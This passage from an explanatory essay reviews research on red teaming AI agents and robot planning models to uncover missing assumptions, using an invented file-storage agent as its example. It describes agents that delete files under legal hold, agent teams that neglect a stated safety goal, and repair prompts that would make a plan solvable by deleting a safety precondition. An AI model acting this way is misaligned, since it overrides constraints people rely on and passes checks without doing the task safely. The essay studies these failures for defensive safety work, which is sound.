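The evidence favors outsiders who did not build the agent but know the place where it will work, such as a records manager or a lawyer. Being new to the project isn't enough, because people who knew more about the subject were better at allowing for missing branches in a fault tree. The evidence that knowledge reduces this bias is reasonably consistent, but it comes from estimates of probability, so it is a plausible guess that such a person will also name the missing factor.

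An organiser choosing who should challenge a plan should look first for people who already doubt it. The evidence for this is modest because it comes mainly from Nemeth's experiments, which measured thoughts and solutions in short discussions. Schwenk's results suggest appointing a devil's advocate if everyone likes the plan.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking broad categories, and a red team can unpack "anything else" without knowing what it contains. Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of danger that experts have tended to overlook, which the team can use as prompts. One is a single event that disables several protections at once, as when a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems. For the storage agent, this could be a file's owner leaving the company, because nobody would then read the warning email or look for the file in the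 recycle bin. Another is the way people respond to a safety measure, as when levees encourage building on flood plains. Staff who dislike the storage agent might write a script that opens all their files twice a year, so the last-opened date would no longer show which files anyone uses.

There is strong evidence that unpacking changes people's probability estimates, and some evidence that it changes their decisions. But it can also make them overrate whatever the prompts mention. A red team that uses prompts should treat the answers as suspicions to test, and estimate probabilities only after someone has checked the facts, for example by asking the legal department how many files are currently under a hold.

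## Red teaming a robot's planning model

Challengers have something exact to question when a robot works from a written planning model. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues from the University of Michigan and NASA's Johnson Space Center applied structured challenge to such models. They want robots to work safely beside people in places such as a lunar habitat. They argue that safety problems are likely when an agent's simplified model omits a detail that turns out to be critical, and they designed their method to look for those details.

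In human-robot red teaming, a red team asks questions about the robot's planning model and a blue team changes the model in response. In these experiments, the red team was mainly a simple chatbot that asked scripted questions, and the blue team was ChatGPT and one of the paper's authors.

### Three levels of challenge

Sheetz and colleagues write a model as

M = (S, A),

where S is a set of symbolic states and A is a set of actions. They number their three levels 2, 3 and 4, after a 2011 scheme for red teams made up entirely of software. That scheme's levels 0 and 1 describe single agents, so a team starts at 2.

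At level 2, a program lists the transitions that the model allows. Each transition is a triple (*s*, *a*, *s′*) of a state, an action, and the resulting state. The blue team reviews the list and can rule out transitions that make no sense or plan a response to unlikely ones.

Level 3 covers the assumptions behind each action. The program turns an action's preconditions into assumptions of the form ({*s*}, *a*), meaning that the robot can reach the states it needs before acting. It turns the effects into assumptions of the form (*a*, {*s*}), meaning that the action will produce the expected states. The blue team can then change the action, add a step that checks the result, or prepare for failure.

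Level 4 is a guided dialogue. The chatbot takes the model and both lists as input, then works through a tree of questions about the model's weaknesses. Some questions are specific to the domain and others are general, such as "Are there external, independently verified resources for identifying failure cases in this domain?" The blue team's answers lead to a new model M′, which the next round starts from.

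The team keeps the model from every round, because a simple early model may be enough for ordinary tasks while a later one covers rare dangers. The team ends the rounds when it judges that the factors still under consideration are negligible.

### Stowing a rock sample

Suppose a robot in a lunar habitat has to put a rock sample in a locker. The robot in one of the physical trials had a similar job, but the starting model described here and the changes to it are invented. The model has three facts, which can be true or false: the robot is holding the sample, the locker is open, and the sample is in the locker. It also has two actions, opening the locker and stowing the sample. In the model, the robot can stow the sample only if it is holding the sample and the locker is open. Afterward, the sample is in the locker and the robot is no longer holding it.

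Three facts that can each be true or false give 2³ = 8 states, so with two actions, level 2 has 16 combinations of state and action. The blue team would rule out the states where the sample is in the robot's hand and in the locker at the same time. In another state, the locker is open but the sample is in neither place, and the robot has no way to reach its goal. The team might add an action for requesting help in that case.

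At level 3, one assumption is that stowing the sample leaves it in the locker, but the sample could stick to the gripper. The team might add a camera check and a new fact, "confirmed", that becomes true only after the check.

In the dialogue that follows, when the chatbot brings up outside resources, ChatGPT might draw on guidance about working near astronauts. It could propose adding the fact "an astronaut is in the workspace" and an action for waiting until the astronaut leaves. Stowing would then require that there be no astronaut in the workspace.

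The model now has five facts and five actions, so level 2 of the next round has 32 × 5 = 160 combinations. Level 3 also has a new assumption to question, because the robot has to know whether the workspace is empty.

### Results in eight domains

For each of eight domains, the researchers wrote a minimal starting model and put it through five rounds. They converted the resulting models to PDDL and gave them to a standard planning program, along with 50 tasks per domain. Each task's starting state included a random selection of things that had gone wrong, and the planner had to reach the goal despite them.

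| Domain | The robot's job | Tasks solved (of 50) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly and repairs | Maintain a home | 50 | 100% |
| Lunar habitat | Help astronauts with experiments | 49 | 98% |
| Vehicle maintenance | Help someone diagnose car trouble | 47 | 94% |
| International travel | Help someone plan a trip | 46 | 92% |
| Cleaning | Clean a house with children and pets | 44 | 88% |
| Mars science team | Do experiments with other robots | 43 | 86% |
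| AI captain | Support a space mission and protect its crew | 39 | 78% |
| Nuclear warfare | Protect people from a missile attack | 32 | 64% |

In total, the planner solved 350 of the 400 tasks, or 87.5%. These figures combine the results of all the models for a domain, and a task apparently counts as solved if the planner could solve it with any of them. A robot at work would also have to pick the right model.

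To study the Mars domain more closely, the researchers ran ten rounds, saved the model after every level, and tested all 30 models on 200 random tasks. Each level improved on the one before. Success also rose from round to round until about the sixth, when it leveled off and the exercise became repetitive.

Sheetz and colleagues conclude that each level builds on the last. That may be right, but the blue team made a few changes at every level, so a model saved after the dialogue had been through more changes than one saved after level 2. The extra changes alone might explain the improvement. Running level 2 three times in a row and comparing the result with one full round would help separate the two explanations.

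### What a solved task means

A planner doesn't check whether its model is accurate. If the blue team adds an action called "repair leak" whose effect is that the leak is gone, the planner can solve tasks that involve a leak, even if no robot could repair one. The 87.5% therefore measures how often the models contained a response to the failures in the tasks, not how often the response would work.

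A bad change can also raise the score. Deleting a precondition never makes a task harder for a planner of this kind, and often makes it easier. If someone removed the requirement that the workspace be empty, the sample-stowing robot would solve at least as many tasks as before, but would be more likely to hit an astronaut. Sheetz and colleagues don't report that anything like this happened, but a count of solved tasks would not reveal it.

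The planner also ignores any fact that no action or goal mentions, so a failure case makes a task harder only if someone has connected it to the rest of the model. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers did this.

### Enumerating within a model and extending it

Every item on the lists at levels 2 and 3 combines facts and actions already in M, so neither list can contain a factor that M leaves out. Making these lists is enumerating within a model. Extending the model means adding the missing factor, which has to come from outside M.

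Sheetz and colleagues state that ChatGPT generated all the new states and actions in these experiments, in response to the red chatbot's prompts. ChatGPT made many suggestions but often struggled to turn them into usable changes, so the author on the blue team narrowed them to two to five at each level. Over five rounds of three levels, that comes to 30 to 75 suggested changes per domain.

For the storage agent, level 2 would list the deletion of an old file whose owner has not replied, and level 3 would list the possibility that the owner had not received the email. A legal hold could come up only in the dialogue, for example if the chatbot's general question about outside resources led ChatGPT to guidance on keeping business records.

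Enumeration still helps, because a dead end, such as the state in which the sample is nowhere, can prompt someone to think of a new action. Enumeration also becomes more useful each time the team extends the model, because one new fact doubles the number of states and people are bad at checking them all. But a report that the team checked thousands of transitions doesn't indicate how many factors the team's model leaves out.

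The author who narrowed the suggestions may have influenced the results as much as ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT named an important hazard and the author passed over it, the final model would omit it and readers would not know why. A list of the rejected suggestions would let others check for this and give some idea of the false alarms. Sheetz and colleagues sensibly limited human input on the red team to avoid biasing the results in its favour, but the human on the blue team had the more powerful role.

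### No brainstorming control

The experiments don't test whether ChatGPT would have done as well by brainstorming without the three levels. The researchers could have asked it what might go wrong and how the planning model should change, repeated this as often as they ran the levels, and had the same person narrow the suggestions each time. If the resulting planning models had also solved 350 tasks, the three levels would not have improved the results.

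The models improved over the rounds, but this is weak evidence for the method, since the starting models were deliberately minimal and almost any sensible addition would have helped.

The researchers also chose the failure cases themselves, though they took them from outside documents, which is better than making them up. The paper cites NASA's list of five hazards of human spaceflight, a US government infographic on nuclear weapons, and an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety. These fit four of the eight domains: the two space domains, nuclear warfare, and the AI captain. The planner solved 163 of 200 tasks (81.5%) in those four domains and 187 of 200 (93.5%) in the other four, for which the paper names no source. The gap may exist because hazards listed by outsiders are harder to anticipate than hazards the researchers thought of, or just because nuclear war is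 harder to plan for than a trip abroad.

The test doesn't seem to have been blind, since the paper doesn't indicate that the author who narrowed the suggestions was unaware of the failure cases. The chatbot's question about outside resources also points the blue team towards the kind of document the cases came from, and ChatGPT had probably seen much of that material in training. Recovering published hazards is useful because a robot should be able to cope with them, but it is much less informative about hazards specific to one habitat or household.

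No independent experts took part, though Sheetz and colleagues list recruiting some as future work. These experts could be most useful if they wrote the failure cases without seeing the models. Adding a brainstorming group for comparison would bring the study close to a grade-three test.

### Why the curve flattened

Sheetz and colleagues describe the Mars model as "saturated" by the sixth round, but it may still be far from complete. Suggestions start to repeat once the challengers run out of ideas, and every round used the same program, the same question tree, ChatGPT and an author of the paper. If together they can think of 40 relevant factors, their suggestions will stop at around 40 whether the true number is 45 or 400.

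The success rate can also flatten because the 200 tasks contained only the failures the researchers had collected. Once the model could handle most of them, even an excellent new idea would hardly raise the score.

Sheetz and colleagues write that repeated rounds do not in themselves solve the problem of unknown unknowns, and they expect the saturation point to depend on the environment and on what the team knows. Yet they also suggest that more rounds would eventually uncover what the models needed for the 50 unsolved tasks. Their results give some reason to doubt this. The Mars model still failed seven tasks after five rounds, and in the longer experiment the gains ended at about the sixth round. Bringing in a new challenger at that point would be more informative than running a seventh. If a habitat engineer added ten good factors in an afternoon, the team would know that the gains had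 stopped because of its own limits. Estimating how many factors remain takes other methods.

### Twelve trials with real robots

The researchers also tested two NASA robots. Using what they learned from the red teaming, they trained a small statistical model for each environment to score possible responses to a hazard. When a robot detected a hazard, it carried out the response with the highest score.

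The iMETRO robot was tested seven times in a simulated lunar habitat and responded properly every time. For instance, it abandoned its task when a person playing an astronaut entered the workspace, and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. Valkyrie, a humanoid robot, succeeded in three of five household trials, bringing the total to ten out of 12, or 83%. This is too few trials to judge reliability well. A robot that handled only 65% of hazards correctly would still pass all seven lunar habitat trials about one time in 20.

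Valkyrie failed twice because it missed hazards. The robots detected some hazards by colour, and the lighting changed how colours looked to the cameras. When Valkyrie missed a hazard, it carried on with its task, as designed. It treated "no hazard detected" as "no hazard", much as a PDDL planner assumes that any fact not listed as true is false. Sheetz and colleagues attribute the failures to perception and call for better hazard detection. Treating an undetected hazard as absent is also an unstated assumption, and the red teaming did not prevent it from causing failures. Carrying on is safe only if nothing dangerous is present, so a challenger could have found the assumption at level 3 by asking how the robot would know whether anything was.

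Other robotics researchers have red teamed on a larger scale by searching for difficult conditions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar et al., 2025) ran more than 500 hardware trials, under 12 unusual conditions, of robots that turn camera images into movements. The predicted success rates were within 0.19 of the real ones on average. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel et al., 2025) altered the shapes of objects until a robot arm failed to handle them. Success on the real arm fell from 90% to as little as 22.5%, and further training on a difficult shape brought it back up to as much as 90%. These studies provide much stronger evidence than 12 trials, but for a different claim. A search over shapes finds the ones that cause failures, but only after someone has decided to vary shape.

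### Follow-up work and other ways to revise a planning model

Sheetz (2025) also presents the method in a doctoral thesis, *Tool-Use Robot Manipulation Tasks for Cooperative and Explainable Operations in Safety-Critical Domains*, after work on furniture assembly and on gripping unfamiliar tools. The thesis abstract claims to demonstrate that a human-robot red team can improve a team's understanding of a domain. The paper claims only the potential for this, which seems right, because its experiments score plans and robot responses and don't measure what people understand. A bibliography page, *Emily Sheetz*, lists the paper as of August 2025 and no later study of the method, though its entries end that year.

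Several other systems revise planning models without a red team, usually after a plan has failed. Some use only the model's existing terms. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher had language models repair flawed domains by adding or removing preconditions and effects, but told them not to introduce new predicates, variables or constants. In *PSALM-V* (2025), a language model looks at what happened when a plan ran and corrects the actions' preconditions and effects, using a given list of predicates. It is told to ignore failures caused by an unstable robot. This keeps hardware problems out of the planning model, but it also discards useful evidence if the robot wobbles because the floor is wet. Neither system could add legal holds to the storage agent's domain, because that would require a new predicate.

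*ExoPredicator* (2025) goes further by giving a language model the record of an attempt that should have worked but failed, and having it invent a few new predicates for conditions that success required. The language model has to write each predicate as code that uses a fixed set of object features, which for the storage agent would be a file's name, owner, size and date. After a lawsuit about lost sales records, the system might invent the predicate "belongs to the sales team", which would protect some of the right files, but because of who owns them rather than because they are under legal hold. To represent holds properly, the agent needs both a new predicate and access to the legal department's list.

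The instructions for a repair also affect what the model changes. In one prompt from *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a language model receives a robot's domain that has failed to produce a plan, with the instruction to make "all necessary fixes to make the problem solvable". Often the domain is wrong. But if the storage agent can't free enough space because half the old files are under a legal hold, the easiest way to make the problem solvable is to delete the precondition that protects those files.

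The prompts in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) warn the language model that it may not have enough information to solve the problem. In that case, it should propose a smaller goal or work out what is missing. This is a much better instruction for finding an unmodelled factor, but at least one of the prompts limits the reply to a domain file and a problem file. A remark such as "find out whether the lawyers need any of these" would go unrecorded unless the model turned it into a predicate or an action.

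*UniDomain*, which learns planning domains for robots from demonstrations, shows that a domain can pass automatic checks and still be incomplete. Among the domains that failed its checks during learning, 39% lacked an important action. A loop of testing and correction fixed every such fault, for a reported success rate of 100%. Yet when the system planned for new tasks, a third of its failures still came from missing actions or predicates. The loop had tested each domain on problems generated for that purpose, and the new tasks needed actions or predicates that those problems did not.

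## Language models as challengers

In the robot experiments, ChatGPT supplied every new state and action, and a person chose which ones to keep. A language model can suggest new states and actions for almost any system. Its training text covers more industries than a red team could recruit from, and it can list a hundred suspected assumptions in minutes. It is harder to tell which of them are real and what the list leaves out.

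### From a description to a list of suspicions

In a typical pipeline, someone gives a model a description of the system, and the model proposes assumptions, hazards or failure stories. Software merges duplicates and removes entries that fail some check, and a person reviews the rest. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), for example, reports that language models effectively worked through STPA's checklist of unsafe commands, and leaves practitioners to decide what to change.

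For the storage agent, the description might be its six lines and the prompt the pre-mortem statement about a manager who urgently needs a file that the agent correctly deleted. The table shows what could happen to one correct suspicion, that some files are under a legal hold.

| Stage | How the legal hold could get lost | How a false suspicion could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing in the six lines suggests a company with lawyers | The description is out of date |
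| Proposals | The prompt asks for ten items, and the hold would have been the twelfth | The model pads its list to reach the number requested |
| Merging | Software treats the hold as a duplicate of another worry | One groundless worry survives in five wordings and looks like five |
| Automatic check | Only one of five models proposed it, so a majority vote removes it | Several models make the same mistake |
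| Human review | The reviewer has never heard of legal holds, or is tired by item 150 | It sounds plausible |

These losses compound. As an invented example, suppose the model proposes the hold 80% of the time, and the proposal then survives merging 95% of the time, the automatic check 70% and human review 80%. The designers would hear about it only 43% of the time.

A program that merges different models' findings can combine separate dangers and miss duplicates. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares findings by their words. It drops common words, divides the number of words two findings share by the total number of distinct words across both, and counts a score above 0.4 as a match. "The agent deletes a file while the owner is on leave" and "The agent deletes a file while it is under a legal hold" share three of seven words and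 score 0.43, so a program using this rule would merge them. "The agent destroys evidence that a court told the company to preserve" describes the same danger as the sentence about the legal hold, but the two share only "agent" and score 0.09. Comparing by meaning found far more matches in the researchers' tests, but some of those may be wrong too.

Human review also gets harder as the list grows. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse the same three machines, one of them an infusion pump. The tersest model listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per machine, and the most thorough listed 183. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about six hours to check 183.

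### Aircraft brakes and a satellite

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software in which a language model does the last two steps of STPA. People still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure.

The researchers tested the software on the aircraft brake example in the STPA Handbook. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the diagram and lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful and none incorrect. In two earlier studies that the paper cites, about half or less of the output was correct.

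The result for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to these extra hazards, and the annotators passed all 22. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The annotators seem to have checked whether each statement made sense without checking whether it was about the brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these scenarios by correctly noting that STPA allows scenarios with no unsafe control action, but their own definition of an incorrect scenario includes one that does not pertain to the system. A few of the 22 may be relevant, since one of the extra hazards is a vehicle coming too close to terrain. Excluding all 22 leaves 27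 good scenarios.

This test can't show what GPT-4o missed, because nobody had a full list of the brakes' hazards. A smaller test measured both misses and false alarms. GPT-4o judged whether a hazard could lead to a loss in 75 pairs from five handbook examples. It found every link that the handbook gives, but in a radiation therapy example, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook. The researchers checked and concluded that the handbook had left out several valid links, including one between exposing a nonpatient to radiation and injuring a nonpatient. An apparent false alarm can therefore be something the experts left out. However, the handbook is public, and GPT-4o may have trained on it.

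### An STPA tool that analyses itself

Tetteh and colleagues reduced one kind of omission by having ordinary code, not the language model, list every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model still draws the control structure, so a controller it omits gets no entries.

Tetteh and colleagues then treated AI safety-analysis tools as the system to be analysed. Their STPA of these tools produced eight governance principles, such as logging every call to the model and treating outside text as untrusted. They also wrote 21 principles for the analyses themselves, such as not inventing safety standards. To test whether the tool could produce these principles unaided, they had it analyse its own description and scanned the output for each one. Two Claude models together covered 18 of the 21 analysis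 principles and all eight governance principles, while a weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. They conclude that the model's ability limits the tool.

The scoring is weak because the scanner looks for keywords that the researchers chose, and no independent safety engineers scored the analyses. The instructions for both pairs also contained all 29 principles, so the models may partly have been repeating what they had just read. A run in which the weaker pair received no principles is more convincing, because it still covered six of the eight governance principles. Over three such runs, the pair averaged 4.7, compared with 3.0 when it had the full instructions. This suggests that models can name many dangers of AI tools without being given a list.

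The scanner's results also depend partly on length. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 66 words to 490, adding detail but no new components, the number of governance principles covered rose from four to eight. But length isn't the whole explanation, because long analyses of a car's emergency braking system triggered almost none of the governance keywords.

### Comparisons with safety engineers

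The largest comparison with experts comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses by certified engineers and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. In every case a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary. The models described what could happen and who was at risk, then rated how common the situation is, how bad the harm would be and how easily the driver could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

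Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for describing the chain of events in its setting, often because the description left out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. The ratings contained errors in both directions:

- The models missed risks. They gave no special safety level to 14.9% of the cases that engineers thought needed one. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, this rose to 41.0%.
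- They also exaggerated risks. In one case the engineers judged that the driver could easily avoid someone crossing 33 metres ahead. A model rated the situation as very hard to control, which raised the required safety level from B to D, the highest.

Two engineers reviewed every reference answer and agreed about 90% of the time before a third settled their differences, so this is a better standard than a keyword scanner, though not a perfect one. As an example of omitted context, Wu and colleagues cite a model that wrote "straight" road where the engineers had "downhill", but the scenario they print doesn't mention a slope. The models are also told what has gone wrong, so the benchmark tests how well they work out the consequences of a failure and provides little evidence of whether they would have thought of it.

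Some other standards would penalise the findings a red team most wants. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores model-generated accident scenarios by their similarity to incidents in a voluntary reporting system, though it acknowledges that such reports under-represent catastrophes. An accident unlike any before it would score badly even if it were possible.

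None of these studies was a blind test for a missing factor, and such a test would be harder to set up for a language model than for people. Assessors can recruit engineers who have never heard of Moerdijk, but a model was probably trained on reports about it. To test a model blind, assessors would need an incident with no published reports.

### Do agents notice what nobody told them?

An agent that notices what its instructions leave out can look for the answer or ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. They ran each task with full instructions and with parts of the instructions vague or missing. The 20,160 runs covered five models and four harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools). The table gives some of the results.

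| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing constraint is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal, because the agent finishes its work as usual instead of soon getting stuck. The legal hold that the storage agent doesn't know about is one such constraint.

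The agents seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received full instructions, the success rate would have risen by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only three when the constraints were missing. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. With one of the four harnesses, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with about 10% with the others.

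The zero in the table is partly due to the study's design. The researchers removed the rules but left in tools that could break them, so an agent could sometimes learn of a rule only by asking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested the opposite situation, in which agents could not ask but could discover every hidden requirement by exploring. In the 156 partly successful attempts they examined, agents often acted on what they saw at the start without looking further. The agents also changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. Extra thinking time raised the scores of two models by about 1.5 points and didn't help the others. More reasoning may be of little use to an agent that has no reason to suspect anything is missing, which is an argument for having someone else look for what it missed.

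### When agents review each other

A second AI agent is an obvious candidate for the challenger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and stay within a budget. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose.

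Teams usually chose worse than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two older models and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

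The researchers tried having dedicated reviewers, the other programmers or the manager approve each piece of work, both with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these approaches reliably closed the gap. Making one programmer responsible for its safety, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

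Whether any agent took responsibility seems to explain much of the gap between single agents and teams. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the recommender task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study included only Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

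The experiment is about acting on a known danger, since the task description stated the safety goal and the teams neglected it. A safety lead for the storage agent would therefore be more likely to make sure someone follows up a suspicion about legal holds than to come up with the suspicion. The role would still be useful, because if one agent reviews the emails and another reviews the recycle bin, each may find nothing wrong, and neither has the job of asking whether the company could lose a file it needs.

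### Shared blind spots

A challenger trained on much the same text as the agent may overlook the same things. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) gives a possible example. Five older models from five companies were nearly perfect at spotting a single sensor reading above its limit. But when several readings rose together and stayed just below their limits, all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning, so their agreement would have misled anyone who took it as reassurance.

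Multiple-choice tests show the same tendency on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Random guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so this problem may persist as models improve.

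Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. If two challengers miss a factor with probabilities m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss it) = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) ).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to false claims that two models both accept. It compares 15 models using judgements read from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each challenger misses 30% of factors, that reduction lowers the chance that both miss a given factor from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using challengers that each miss only 20% lowers it to 9.8%. Pairing across families also made little difference in the paper's own data. The share of false claims that both models accepted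 was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with a second way of reading the activations it was slightly higher across families. But judging a given claim is different from thinking of a missing factor, and nobody seems to have measured this correlation for omissions.

Song's experiment comes closer, because its 150 planted errors included missing functions and situations that a program's author had not handled. Two reviews by the model that had apparently written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to discard one set of same-model reviews of doubtful origin and could not verify the rest.

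The case for using language models is their broad knowledge, but different models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A correct minority is of little use on an exam, which needs one answer, but a red team can keep every suggestion and check it. It should therefore pool the models' lists instead of taking a vote, although this produces more false alarms.

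A model may name a factor that local experts may forget, such as legal holds. The agent's own model has probably read about legal holds too, but nothing in its nightly routine brings them up. A fresh session of the same model, asked a different question, could be enough to catch an omission like this. It would not be enough to establish a fact known only inside the company, such as the existence of a script that opens every file at night without updating its date. A model might suggest that such a script could exist, but someone would have to ask the IT department whether it does.

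## Testing suspected assumptions and estimating how many remain

The IT department can confirm that a script opens every file at night, but it can't confirm what the agent will do when the files' dates are misleading. Testers can find that out only by putting the agent in an environment where the suspected assumption is false.

Testers first rewrite the suspicion as a condition that is either true or false of an environment, such as "No old file with a silent owner is under a legal hold." "The agent may not understand legal matters" is too vague, and "No file that the agent deletes is under a legal hold" is better but depends partly on what the agent does. Because the first condition describes only the environment, testers can build one environment where it is true and another where it is false, keeping everything else the same. They run the agent many times in both, compare the outcomes,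 and check whether the agent noticed the change. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the condition is the cause.

### A paired test of the storage agent

Suppose the storage agent runs on a language model and can open the company's shared folders, one of which contains a notice from the legal department telling staff to preserve a file. For each run, the testers make a fresh copy of the store and pick a random old file whose owner has not replied. The notice names a different file in one environment and the chosen file in the other. Both environments contain a notice, so its presence alone can't explain a difference in the agent's behavior. A third version also mentions the hold in the agent's instructions, without saying what to do about it.

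The table gives invented results for 100 runs of each version.

| | File not under a hold | File under a hold | File under a hold, and the instructions mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the notice | 58 | 60 | 71 |
| Agent wrote that the file was under a hold | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Agent deleted the file | 96 | 80 | 5 |

The hold lowers the deletion rate from 96% to 80%. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference is

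0.96 − 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.16 ± 0.09,

or about 7 to 25 percentage points. The notice has some effect, but the agent still deletes 80% of held files, with an interval of 72% to 88%. In the earlier example, one old file in a hundred was under a hold and losing it cost 500. Even a 72% deletion rate would then cost an average of 3.6 per old file, while harmless deletions gain less than 1. The company doesn't need more runs to know that the agent isn't ready.

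The other rows help in choosing a fix. In 40 of the 80 runs that ended in deletion, the agent never opened the notice, which an instruction to check it might fix. In 30, the agent opened the notice but wrote nothing about a hold. In the remaining ten, it mentioned the hold and deleted the file anyway, so the company would probably also want software that refuses to delete held files.

Testers should score the outcome by checking whether the file still exists. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models agreed only moderately when judging how agents had behaved, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their kappa was 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with the known truth.

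### Injecting novelties

Researchers call a deliberate change to an agent's environment a novelty. *NovGrid* (2022) provides a simple grid world where a tester can introduce novelties, such as changing which key opens a door. *NovelGym* (2024) adds that a change is a novelty only relative to what an agent knows and perceives. Flipping a room's layout disrupts an agent that relies on the old layout, but perhaps not one that finds its way with laser sensors.

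A more recent method tests assumptions drawn from an agent's own successful solutions. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 solve command-line tasks and then list what its solutions took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder. Their software, AGNI, changed the tasks to break one of these assumptions at a time. It kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least one attempt.

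Seven models then tried 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. Average success fell from 84% to 53% on the first collection, from 64% to 38% on the second, and from 56% to 40% on the third. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. In the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the changed ones (61.9% against 74.7%).

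Singh and colleagues also ran a version that told the agent about the change but not how to respond, which recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Failing to notice the change was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%.

These figures don't measure how often real changes make agents fail, because AGNI kept only changes that defeated the original solution. Newer models may also perform better. A more serious limitation for assumption red teaming is that AGNI leaves the grading unchanged. If the grader checks only free space, a legal hold doesn't make the original solution fail, so AGNI would discard that change even though it matters.

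The storage agent also gets no error message when it deletes a file under legal hold, whereas an agent that tries to write to a read-only folder does get one. *When Tools Fail* (2026) classifies tool faults as explicit or implicit, and as transient or permanent. Testers could use the same categories to vary whether the store refuses the deletion and whether the hold lasts for a day or for years.

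An agent may see information and still not act on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On one, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%. This is imperfect evidence that agents overlook useful information, since some may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. But agents used the planted solutions more often when instructed to investigate every file they discovered, and the same prompt also gave the best results on the original tasks.

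### Adaptive stress testing

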